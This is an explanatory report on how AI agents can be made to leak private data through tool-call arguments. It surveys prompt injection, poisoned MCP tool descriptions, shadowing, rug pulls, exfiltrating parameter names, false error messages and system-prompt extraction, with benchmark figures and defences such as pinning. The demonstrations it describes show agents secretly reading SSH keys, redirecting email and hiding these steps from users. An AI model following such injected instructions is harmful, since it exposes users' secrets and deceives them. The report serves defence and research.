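# Covert data exfiltration by AI agents through tool-call arguments

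## How an AI agent can be made to send private data out

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some text, asks to use a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it can answer the user. Tools are programs the model can call by name, for example to search the web or read a file. People connect agents to their email, documents and source code, so the model's context, which is the text available to it at a given moment, often contains private data. Exfiltration is the security term for moving such data to a party with no right to it.

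To call a tool, a model writes the tool's inputs, drawing on whatever its context contains. An attacker who can influence what the model writes can get private data into a request that leaves the user's system while the user sees a normal answer. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products in which researchers had found exfiltration attacks by June 2025. Willison adds that vendors fixed almost all of those attacks promptly, usually by blocking the specific route by which data could leave.

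### One tool call from start to finish

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or somebody else's. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, and it runs one client for each server to handle the connection.

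Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates the whole exchange with a weather tool. The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns the tool's name (`weather_current`), a description of what it does, and a schema that declares its parameters. The required `location` parameter can be any string, and the optional `units` parameter must be metric, imperial or kelvin. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry that the model can use.

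The tool descriptions go into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, function definitions enter the system message, the block at the start of the context that carries the developer's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's text. Newer OpenAI models can load some definitions only when a task needs them, but those definitions still go into the prompt. Text written by the server's author can therefore appear alongside the developer's instructions before the user has typed anything.

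Now the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives each parameter a value, called an argument. Here the arguments are "San Francisco" and "imperial". The host intercepts this text and the client sends it to the server, so the model never contacts the server itself. The server runs its code and returns a line of text giving the weather as 68°F and partly cloudy, which the host adds to the context. The model reads that line and either answers the user or writes another call.

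Nothing in this exchange requires the `location` argument to come from what the user typed. The schema restricts only the argument's form, and a string field accepts a city, a street address or a page of correspondence. Models also copy text from the context into arguments during normal use. In the design guidance of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a shopping server returns a basket number, and the model includes it in the arguments of its next call. A model can copy a private sentence into an argument in the same way. OpenAI advises developers to have code supply any value they already know, such as an order number, instead of asking the model for it. The advice concerns reliability, but it also prevents the model from putting other text in those fields.

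The server receives the tool's name, the arguments and some technical metadata, but not the conversation. The arguments arrive as readable text, so whoever operates a remote server can read and keep anything the model puts in them. The author of a local server sees the arguments only if the server's code sends them on.

### Why text in the context can act as an instruction

Models follow instructions, but they read them in the same stream as data. The system prompt, user request, web pages and tool results are all "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (word fragments), as Willison puts it. A model can therefore obey text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, a weakness he named prompt injection in 2022.

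Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent defence, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

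Developers label text in the context by role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to treat tool output as information without authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of a tag. When they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the results more than its tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was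 wrapped in user tags.

In 1,000 attempts to make agents exfiltrate data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the same confusion, from 2% where the probes measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. A model without a boundary can still resist injected commands, and plain ones mostly failed in one of the team's agent tests. But that resistance depends on the model's judgement of a text, which an attacker can try to mislead.

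*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) expresses the limit mathematically. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap makes some error unavoidable. The overlap is certain for single tokens, since "you" or "write" has the same starting representation wherever it occurs. The paper only assumes overlap for the later, context-dependent representations that drive a tool call.

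The result also doesn't estimate how often a real model will err. The property that Pant and colleagues prove unattainable is that decisions about tools and refusals depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. This property would not guarantee safety, since a model that obeyed an injected command in every possible wording would have it. The paper's list of exceptions may be more useful. The theorem does not cover systems in which a program outside the model authorises each tool call, and these include defences that label data and check the labels before a call.

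### Direct injection, indirect injection and tool poisoning

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to extract a hidden system prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes text that the agent will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model in a recruiter's screening tool to approve it. This attack works during normal use of the tool.

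In tool poisoning, an attacker puts the injection in a tool's description or schema, as the security company Invariant Labs showed in early demonstrations. A poisoned description enters the context when the tool's definition loads, in the part of the prompt reserved for trusted instructions, whereas a hostile web page enters only if the agent opens it, and is labelled as tool output. The description can affect how the model uses other tools even if the model never calls the poisoned one. The injection can also be a required parameter instead of an explicit command. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, found that models that refuse an open request for their hidden instructions may copy them into a tool's arguments when a parameter requires them, because filling in a required field looks like routine work.

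Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it puts their own users' data at risk.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite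 the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission on the user's behalf because it had no way to tell that permission apart from the authority the user gave it.

An agent with access to someone's mailbox is a deputy in this sense. It holds the user's authority to read and send email, and a stranger's email can direct how it uses that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a program has to state which authority it is using. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", because they cannot reliably tell whose request they are serving. He recommends limiting what the deputy can do. For example, while an agent processes a stranger's text, it would have only the privileges the stranger would have.

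Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for identifying agents that are vulnerable to data theft. These agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A single server can provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests that exposed private content. More often, users create the combination themselves, since MCP encourages them to mix tools from different sources. A malicious tool provides two of the three conditions, because its description is untrusted content and its arguments can carry data out, so the user only has to supply the private data.

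### What a leak requires

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for a leak through a malicious tool. The agent must select the tool for the task, it must pass private context as arguments, and the tool's code must transmit those arguments to the attacker. They argue that earlier work concentrated on selection and transmission and neglected the passing of context. But a tool normally receives only what the model passes to it, so malicious code alone cannot obtain the user's current request or the conversation so far. Saved memories and document collections are more exposed, because if the tool runs with the agent's permission to read files, its code can open them without the model's help.

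Xie and colleagues list more specific requirements for the case they study, the leak of an agent's hidden instructions. The secret must be in the context when the model writes the arguments. The attacker must control the description of a connected tool, and at least one required field must have room for useful text. The attacker must also be able to observe the arguments, and nothing may remove the secret along the way. In the weather example, `location` has enough room, whereas `units`, with three permitted values, can convey almost nothing in a single call.

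An agent can also leak private data when none of its tools is malicious, by following instructions in a web page or an email. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google Mail and Google Drive. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which an attacker has written. The agent follows the instructions in it, fetches a file from the user's Drive, and emails a password from that file to the attacker. In 100 trials on each of two Llama 3.1 models, the password leaked 99% of the time. The result is evidence that this route works, but those models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how current agents behave.

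| What has to happen | Malicious tool | Honest tools, hostile page or email |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction enters the context | When the tool's description loads | When the agent reads the page or email |
| The agent picks a tool that can carry data | The attacker's tool has to win out over other tools | The user has already installed a suitable one for everyday work |
| Private data goes into the arguments | The model copies it from the context | The model copies it, often after a further call to fetch it |
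| The data reaches the attacker | The tool's code sends it on, or the attacker runs the server | The tool delivers it to a place the attacker can read, often one the model has written into the arguments |

The last row matters most for defence. A malicious tool has its destination built in, so a reviewer who reads the code may find it. Reading the code would reveal nothing in the Gmail case, because the email tool worked as intended and the model wrote the recipient's address as an ordinary argument.

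### Two senses of "covert"

A leak can be covert because the user never sees the call. The Model Context Protocol specification says client software "SHOULD" show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration, and that a human should be able to refuse any call. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, and products differ. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which lets its coding agent Claude Code run most tool calls without asking first, the default on several subscription plans. Even an approval dialog may not help much. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, reproduces one that shows the call but leaves the stolen messages past the edge of the window, in an interface that hides its horizontal scrollbar.

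A leak can also be covert because a reviewer who inspects the entire call does not recognise it. The data may be encoded so that it looks like a meaningless identifier, or it may be in plain language in a field where the tool seems to need it, so the reviewer takes it for ordinary input. Better dialogs and fuller logs help reveal calls that nobody would otherwise see, but they help much less when a call passes inspection. Automatic filters that search outgoing text for known secrets can also miss encoded or paraphrased data.

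### Who the attacker may be

An attacker who writes a malicious tool controls its name, description, parameters and code. In the scenario that Jia and colleagues study, the attacker knows which agent product the victim uses but not which model runs it, what the user will ask, or which other tools are present. The attacker can install the same agent and test the tool in advance. The victim still has to install the tool, so attackers publish such tools in public directories.

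A tool can also become malicious later if its maintainer changes it or, as Gaire and colleagues describe, if someone else tampers with an installer or an update. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and client software can subscribe to notices of changes and fetch the new descriptions. Willison wrote in April 2025 that some clients showed users a tool's description at the start but did not alert them when it changed. A user's approval could therefore remain in effect after the description had changed.

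An attacker who controls only a web page, email or shared document cannot change the model, the system prompt or any tool's code. The attacker also needs the user to have connected tools that can reach private data and send it somewhere the attacker can read it. But the user does not have to install anything from the attacker, and sending an email is enough if the agent reads the user's inbox.

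## Poisoned tool descriptions and spare parameters

The standard example of tool poisoning, from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), is a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also declares a third parameter, a text field that plays no part in the sum. The tool's description opens with an accurate line about addition, then a longer passage tells the model to read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in the text field. The passage falsely claims that the tool will not work otherwise. One file is a configuration file of Cursor, a popular coding agent, and typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers. The other is a private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines.

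When Invariant Labs connected this tool to Cursor and asked the agent to add numbers, it read both files and sent their contents to the server in the spare field. The passage also included instructions to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not mention the files, so the visible answer was about arithmetic. Cursor showed a permission dialog before the call, but the dialog did not show the whole argument.

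The code in this example only adds the numbers. If the server is remote, the code needs no network request of its own to get the files to the attacker. A reviewer of the source would find nothing out of place except the description and one unused parameter. Many clients at the time did not show users the full description, although the model received all of it.

Invariant Labs published screenshots of its runs but did not report how many attempts it made. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a widely used agent could follow such a description in 2025, but it does not show how reliably the agent did so.

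### Shadowing a trusted tool

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted one offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address, and that the real recipient would be worked out afterwards. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, the agent addressed the message to the attacker. It did not tell the user about the change, which appeared only in the arguments of the call.

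Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Shadowing does not require the agent to select the malicious tool, which is the first of Jia and colleagues' conditions for a leak. The log contains an ordinary call to a trusted tool. The operator of the email server can do little about it because they do not control which other tool descriptions are in the context. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes risk as a property of the whole session, not of any single server.

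Shadowing differs from a name collision, in which two servers offer tools with the same name and the agent may call the wrong one. For collisions, the Model Context Protocol specification advises software that merges tool lists to distinguish the tools, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. These prefixes do not prevent shadowing, because shadowing does not change the trusted tool's name or definition.

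### Descriptions that change after approval

A server can also show the user a harmless description at approval and replace it with a malicious one later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it with a known problem in public software repositories, where a package can become malicious after people come to rely on it. A server that combined a rug pull with shadowing could redirect an agent without appearing in the log that the user sees.

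According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, clients often tie approval to a tool's name or to the current session. They typically do not fetch the full definition again before each call and check it against the one the user accepted, so the substitution triggers no new prompt if the name stays the same.

The programs developers use to catch disruptive updates miss the change too. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, points out that rewording a description alters the behaviour of every agent that depends on the tool. But the schema stays the same and no versioning rule applies.

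In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) audited the code of 11 agent frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build agents. They found that none, including LangChain and Google's ADK, compares a tool's description with an earlier version to detect changes. The frameworks also request the tool list at most once per session, so a changed description would normally take effect the next time the agent starts, when the framework has no record of the old one.

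### Triggers, schemas and false errors

A poisoned description can take effect partway through a conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* presents a supposed spell-checking tool whose description instructs the model to send it the entire conversation so far, including the output of other tools, when a common polite phrase occurs. The description presents this as a compliance requirement. Until the phrase occurs, the user talks to the agent as usual.

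Trail of Bits, a security firm, explains why an attacker would delay the theft. Getting a malicious server into circulation can take a long time, and a single researcher who notices it can end the operation. The firm compares this to the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, which somebody inserted piece by piece over nearly two years. A tool that steals data on every call gives researchers more chances to notice. A trigger can also select valuable material, for example by waiting for text in the format of a bank account number or an access key. Testing the tool before installation may not expose the theft, because the tester would have to meet the trigger condition by chance.

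Nor does the instruction have to be in the description. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, modified the server software to put instructions in four other parts of a tool's schema and observed how Cursor responded. Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, got these results:

| Where the instruction was | What happened in Cursor |
|---|---|
| A parameter's data type | Cursor rejected the schema as invalid |
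| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor refused the call because it contained an unknown parameter |
| An invented extra field | Cursor accepted the field and the model complied |
| A parameter's name | The model complied |

Cursor's validation caused both failures. Cursor checked the parts of the schema that it needed to make a valid call, but the model also acted on text that had no technical function. Kosman notes that MCP did not require clients to validate types as strictly as Cursor did, so another client might have let more through. Schemas have since become more flexible. The July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) permits any keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, which tools use to declare their parameters.

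Kosman's other demonstration puts nothing malicious anywhere in the tool's definition. The agent calls a calculator, which returns a false error message with a request for the contents of a private file. To resolve the error, the model reads the file with another server's tool and repeats the call with the contents included. The calculator then returns the correct sum. In a second version, the tool's code is harmless too, because it only relays responses from an outside weather service. That service sends the false error, and it can return normal responses during testing and send the error only later.

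This attack exploits behaviour that MCP encourages. The specification says clients "SHOULD" pass tool execution errors, such as one caused by a departure date in the past, to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified that invalid inputs count as execution errors, for the same reason. Agents therefore recover from mistakes more often, but a server can also answer any call with a request for different arguments, and nothing in the format distinguishes a real validation error from a false one.

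### Parameter names that need no instruction

Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, got private data out of a model without giving it any instruction. Pearcy works for the security company HiddenLayer and also used an addition tool, with a short and truthful description. The only suspicious element was an additional parameter whose name described a kind of data. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the tool from Claude Desktop, it filled the parameter with data of that kind. With different names, Pearcy obtained:

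- the tools available from all connected servers
- the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, whichever server they went to
- the conversation so far
- the model's name and its reasoning
- the system prompt

A model could have invented plausible text for these fields, so Pearcy compared two of them with other evidence. The reasoning in the argument closely resembled the reasoning Claude showed the user. The system prompt was very similar to already public versions of Claude's prompt, with some differences, such as information about the model's knowledge cut-off. These similarities make it unlikely that the model invented all of the text, but they don't confirm every line. Pearcy also warns that the responses varied and that finding effective names took perseverance, but gives no success rate.

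A filter that searches the description for commands finds nothing, because the description contains none. The model is also behaving normally, since using tools requires it to infer from a parameter's name what to put there. Some legitimate tools do need sensitive context, so whether a parameter is suspicious depends on what the tool is for. A parameter that requests the conversation makes sense in a tool that passes a customer's chat to a human colleague, but not in one that adds numbers.

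Pearcy's parameters elicited text that was already available to the model. The parameter name in Kosman's test referred to a file, which the agent then read. A name alone can therefore cause an agent to take an additional action as well as disclose information.

Pearcy recommends that clients refuse to run tools with unused parameters. A client could do this for a local server whose source code it can inspect, but a remote server gives it only the schema, which doesn't show what the code does with a parameter's value.

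### Hidden instructions from coding agents

Xie and colleagues tested six coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae) and found that models copy hidden instructions into required fields. They compared their method, ToolLeak, with nine methods that request the system prompt in the chat. They ran each agent with several models from 2025, for a total of 25 combinations of agent and model.

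The makers of most of these agents do not publish their prompts, so the researchers had no original to compare with. They pooled all the distinct sentences that any method extracted, and scored each method on its best attempt out of ten:

score = sentences recovered by this method ÷ distinct sentences recovered by all methods

ToolLeak had the highest score in 18 of the 25 combinations, and in most of those 18, every chat method scored zero. Many scores were a perfect 1.00, but a method gets 1.00 by definition if it is the only one to recover anything, even a small part of the prompt. A second test gives a better measure of completeness. The researchers simulated the six agents using prompts that had already leaked to a public repository, and measured how similar in meaning the extracted text was to those prompts. ToolLeak averaged between 0.89 and 0.96 out of 1 for each agent, and no other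 method averaged above 0.70.

The exceptions suggest why the method works. In four of the five agents that offered GPT-5, no method extracted anything from it. In Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the usual pattern reversed, with one chat method recovering 87% of the pooled sentences and ToolLeak 13%. Xie and colleagues attribute the reversal to stricter filtering of tool arguments than of chat. If that is right, developers had mostly taught models to protect the prompt in conversation and could extend that protection to tool arguments, since models have no inherent blind spot there.

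A leaked system prompt is usually less harmful than a leaked key. The prompt is the same for everyone, so an attacker can extract it from their own copy of the product without targeting a victim. But the prompt is in the same context as the user's messages, and Pearcy's results indicate that those messages can be leaked by the same route.

### An invoice agent, phase by phase

In June 2026, Microsoft combined several of these elements in a finance department scenario that illustrates a pattern and names no victim. Microsoft says such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but gives no cases or numbers.

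The department's agent helps analysts with supplier invoices. It can query a database of approved suppliers, read email in Outlook, and call an outside company's server that validates bank details. The manager responsible for the service has reviewed and approved that server, but nobody has carried out a separate security review.

In phase 1, a developer publishes an update to the validation server that adds an instruction to the tool's description. The instruction is to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them, and include the summary as an additional parameter. The stated purpose is fraud detection. The manager approved the earlier version of the server, and that approval remains in place. The tool's name and its summary for users stay the same, so checking them again would not reveal the change.

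**In phase 2, the agent accepts the new text.** MCP passes updated descriptions on to the agent. In some configurations, a changed description does not require new approval, so the original approval carries over and the new text takes effect without anyone reading it.

In **phase 3**, an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, but the agent also retrieves the 30 invoices. The database allows the query because the agent is using the analyst's permissions, which cover invoices. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses legitimate permissions for a purpose set by whoever wrote the tool description.

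In phase 4, the agent sends the summary and the bank details to the validation server. The network controls allow the connection because the company added the server to its allowlist when it approved the tool. The server replies that the details are valid and forwards the summary to the attacker, outside the company's systems. The analyst gets a normal answer, and with default settings there may be no alert.

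Every check in this scenario is for permission, which the tool, the analyst and the destination all have. No check compares the data in the call with the analyst's question, which required at most one supplier's details. Microsoft recommends several controls that would add such a comparison or limit the damage, including software that inspects tool parameters for sensitive data and human approval for access to financial records. For the change in phase 1, it recommends treating tool descriptions like system prompts and reviewing every update on critical agents.

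### Pinning descriptions and asking again

Pinning is the technical version of that review. When a user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The client recomputes the hash each time it receives the definition again and, if the hash has changed, blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its original notification, and Trail of Bits advised alerting users or administrators whenever a description changes. One existing product, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, fingerprints each tool's description and schema to detect rug pulls.

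Pinning would have stopped the invoice attack at phase 2, provided that the reviewer recognised the new passage as malicious. How much it detects depends on what the hash covers:

| What is malicious | Hash of the description | Hash of description and schema |
|---|---|---|
| A description that changed after approval | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| A parameter name or schema field that changed after approval | Misses it | Detects the change |
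| A definition that was malicious from the start | Misses it | Misses it |
| The tool's output, such as a false error | Misses it | Misses it |
| The server's code | Misses it | Misses it |

Kosman's tests are a good reason to include the schema. But most of the 2025 demonstrations used tools that were malicious from the start, and pinning their definitions would have preserved the attack, so a person or an automated check still has to judge whether the first version is safe.

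Shaikh and Montaruli tried to automate that judgement with a simple scanner. It flags descriptions that contain typical patterns of instruction or encoded text, or that are unusually long. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of the nine false alarms referred to a neighbouring tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use it instead. Some of the attacks it missed had no instruction in the description. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that scanning needs to be combined with change detection and checks on tool output.

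Pinning also causes false alarms. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine update in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions and each change sets off an alert, because a hash cannot distinguish better wording from an attack. The blog suggests sending changes that come with a new version number to a re-approval queue and reserving security alerts for the rest. That reduces false alarms, but the invoice attack also arrived as an ordinary update, so reviewers would have to read the new text closely.

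### How vendors and the protocol have responded

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, because a malicious server decides whether to announce a change. LangChain said that its library should pass on information exactly as it receives it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, replying about its AutoGen framework, said that the attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack took a similar position but agreed to clarify its documentation.

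A malicious server can fail to announce a change, as the MCP maintainers point out, but pinning does not depend on an announcement because the client makes the comparison itself. The maintainers' answer also assumes that hosts review calls. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired tools that can do destructive things, such as deleting data, with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the call could proceed without any enforced approval. Tools that only receive data are a different category, but there is little reason to expect stricter review for them.

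Microsoft's reply is harder to reconcile with its invoice scenario. In that scenario, the customer had reviewed the server and decided to trust it, and the attack succeeded because the customer still trusted the server after the reviewed text had changed. Documentation that calls servers trusted leaves customers to notice when a server is no longer trustworthy.

Model Context Protocol (2025) added a page of security best practices in June and updated the guidance in November. The July 2026 revision requires servers to offer the same tools on every connection, except where users have different permissions, but a malicious server can ignore this requirement. Tool lists now carry a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, after which a client can fetch new descriptions. The revision does not require clients to store a tool's definition, compare it with a later one, or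 ask the user for approval again.

A proposal to add pinning to the protocol was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design document for software that controls MCP traffic. The project decided to implement it without waiting. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly concluded in May that secure default behaviour has to come from careful implementation and validation tools as well as clearer specifications.

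### Whether the attacks still work in 2026

These attacks do work, but much less often on the most resistant models. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. These figures include attempts to contact the attacker as well as confirmed thefts. Across all models, the most successful type of attack, which they call parameter binding, succeeded in 51.9% of runs, while shadowing succeeded in 13.9%. Judging by the number of runs, each of these two figures appears to come from a single scenario, so neither is a reliable estimate for the whole type.

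The published results for Pearcy's parameter names and for ToolLeak come only from 2025 models. Xie and colleagues also tested whether a malicious tool could make a coding agent run a harmful command, and they repeated that experiment on newer products. With Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor, the success rate fell from 100% in the older release to 10% in the newer one. The model was the same, so the improvement must have come from Cursor, and the researchers attribute it to a change in how Cursor presents tools. Cursor and Claude Code now initially give the model only the tools' names, without the full descriptions.

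Training has helped as well. In the newer release of Cline, which has no comparable redesign, the attack succeeded every time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never with Sonnet 4.6. But newer models are not always safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in every attempt in Cline, Windsurf and Trae. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that, in tests of another attack through MCP servers, the same model could refuse in one coding client and leak files in another.

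Showing only tool names should be particularly useful against shadowing, which depends on the description of a tool that the agent never calls. If that description stays out of the context, it cannot redirect a trusted tool. Showing only names offers less protection when the user wants the malicious tool, because the model then needs its parameters to write the call.

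## How often agents hand over their context

In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a poisoned tool description could work, but not how often it would. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published that August, was the first large measurement. The researchers built 1,348 test cases from 45 live MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. Each case combines an ordinary user request with one additional tool whose description contains a malicious instruction. The researchers recorded which tools each model tried to call, and with what arguments, across 20 model settings. Some models were tested twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off.

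The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across the settings. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning off was the least, at 5.1%. Models rarely refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the attacker's instruction were not there.

### What counts as a success

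MCPTox contains three types of attack. In each, a legitimate tool performs the harmful action, and the agent never needs to call the attacker's tool.

| Type | What the malicious description does | Example | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function hijacking, explicit trigger | Diverts a request for the attacker's own tool to a more powerful one | The user asks for the time, and the model reads a private file | 36.7% |
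| Function hijacking, implicit trigger | Adds a step to an ordinary task | The user asks for a new file, and the model first reads a private key | 26.7% |
| Parameter tampering, implicit trigger | Changes an argument in a call to another tool | The user writes to a colleague, and the model enters the attacker's address | 46.7% |

Invariant Labs called parameter tampering "shadowing". Wang and colleagues suggest that it works best because the model still calls the tool the user wanted, and only one value is wrong. It may not work best on newer models, since it was far from the most successful attack in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

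Wang and colleagues count an attack as a success when the model emails private data to the attacker's address, but also when it only reads a private key. In the second case the key is in the context but still inside the user's system, and the attacker needs another step to get it out. The success rates therefore don't measure how often data leaks.

A call to the attacker's own tool also counts as a failure, because it is less stealthy. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures. They may be the most important cases for leaks through arguments, because a remote server receives whatever the model writes there. The 36.5% figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how often data would escape.

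Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, applied a stricter criterion, counting a leak only if protected content reached a destination the attacker controlled and the log of protocol messages linked that outcome to the attacker's input. They disregarded the agent's own account of its actions, which can omit or misname the tools it called. In 2,579 runs on four models, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. These rates include some unauthorised actions that are not leaks, because one of the three workflows involves cryptocurrency transfers.

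### How much of the context reaches the attacker

Neither of these experiments measured how much private text the model copies. Jia and colleagues did so in August 2026 with ContextLeak, a method for writing the name and description of a malicious tool. They simulated users who each had a task, a short conversation history and a handful of ordinary tools, and gave every user's agent the malicious tool as well. They then measured two things. The first is how often the agent calls the tool:

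selection rate = users whose agent called the malicious tool ÷ all users

The second is how closely the arguments match the private text. If A is the text in the arguments and C is the text the attacker wants, then

edit-distance score = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Here |A| and |C| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. Lev(A, C) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if no token matches.

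Suppose the user writes "Find a clinic near Leeds for my asthma" and each of the eight words is a token. If the model puts "Find a clinic near Leeds" in the argument, three words are missing, so the score is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. If it writes "asthma clinic Leeds", the distance is six and the score is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The second argument scores lower, but only it discloses the user's illness. The score measures how exact a copy is, so an argument with a low score can still leak important information. Jia and colleagues therefore also report similarity of meaning, which they calculate with a separate language model.

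Jia and colleagues developed the descriptions using Qwen-3-8B. With that model, the agent selected the malicious tool for 92% of users, and the score for the user's prompt was 0.99. The same approach worked on models they had not used in development. They calculate the score only for users whose agent selected the tool, so it can be high even when the selection rate is fairly low. The last column below is the product of the two, which is the average score over all users if an agent that ignored the tool scores zero.

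| Model | Selection rate | Score where selected | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The models differ much more in how often they call the tool than in what they send when they do. Longer material also leaked. For the conversation history, GPT-5.1 had a selection rate of 0.67 and a score of 0.91. When the target was the list of the user's other tools, it selected the malicious tool for 85% of users and disclosed an average of 84% of their names.

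These results depend on a tool description that elicits the context, not just one that makes the tool attractive. Jia and colleagues compared ContextLeak with an earlier method that only tries to make a tool appealing to the model. With the earlier method, agents running Qwen-3-8B selected the tool for 34% of users, and the score for the user's prompt was 0.20. An agent that calls an unfamiliar tool normally sends it something related to the task, but rarely a copy of the whole request.

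A separate test ran Claude Code, a commercial product, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 tasks with 20 tools each. The agent selected the malicious tool in 22 tasks, and in those the edit-distance score was 0.77 and the similarity of meaning was 0.96. The selection rate was much lower than in the main experiment, but Sonnet's judgement may not be the only reason. The malicious tool had about 19 competitors in this test, compared with the usual three to five in the main experiment, and Jia and colleagues found elsewhere that more competing tools make the attack less effective.

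All of these rates apply only when the user has already installed the malicious tool. They also don't measure how often agents hand over data fetched by other tools, such as emails, files or database records. In most runs the agent called only the malicious tool, so its context contained no such data.

### Models with the instruction trained in

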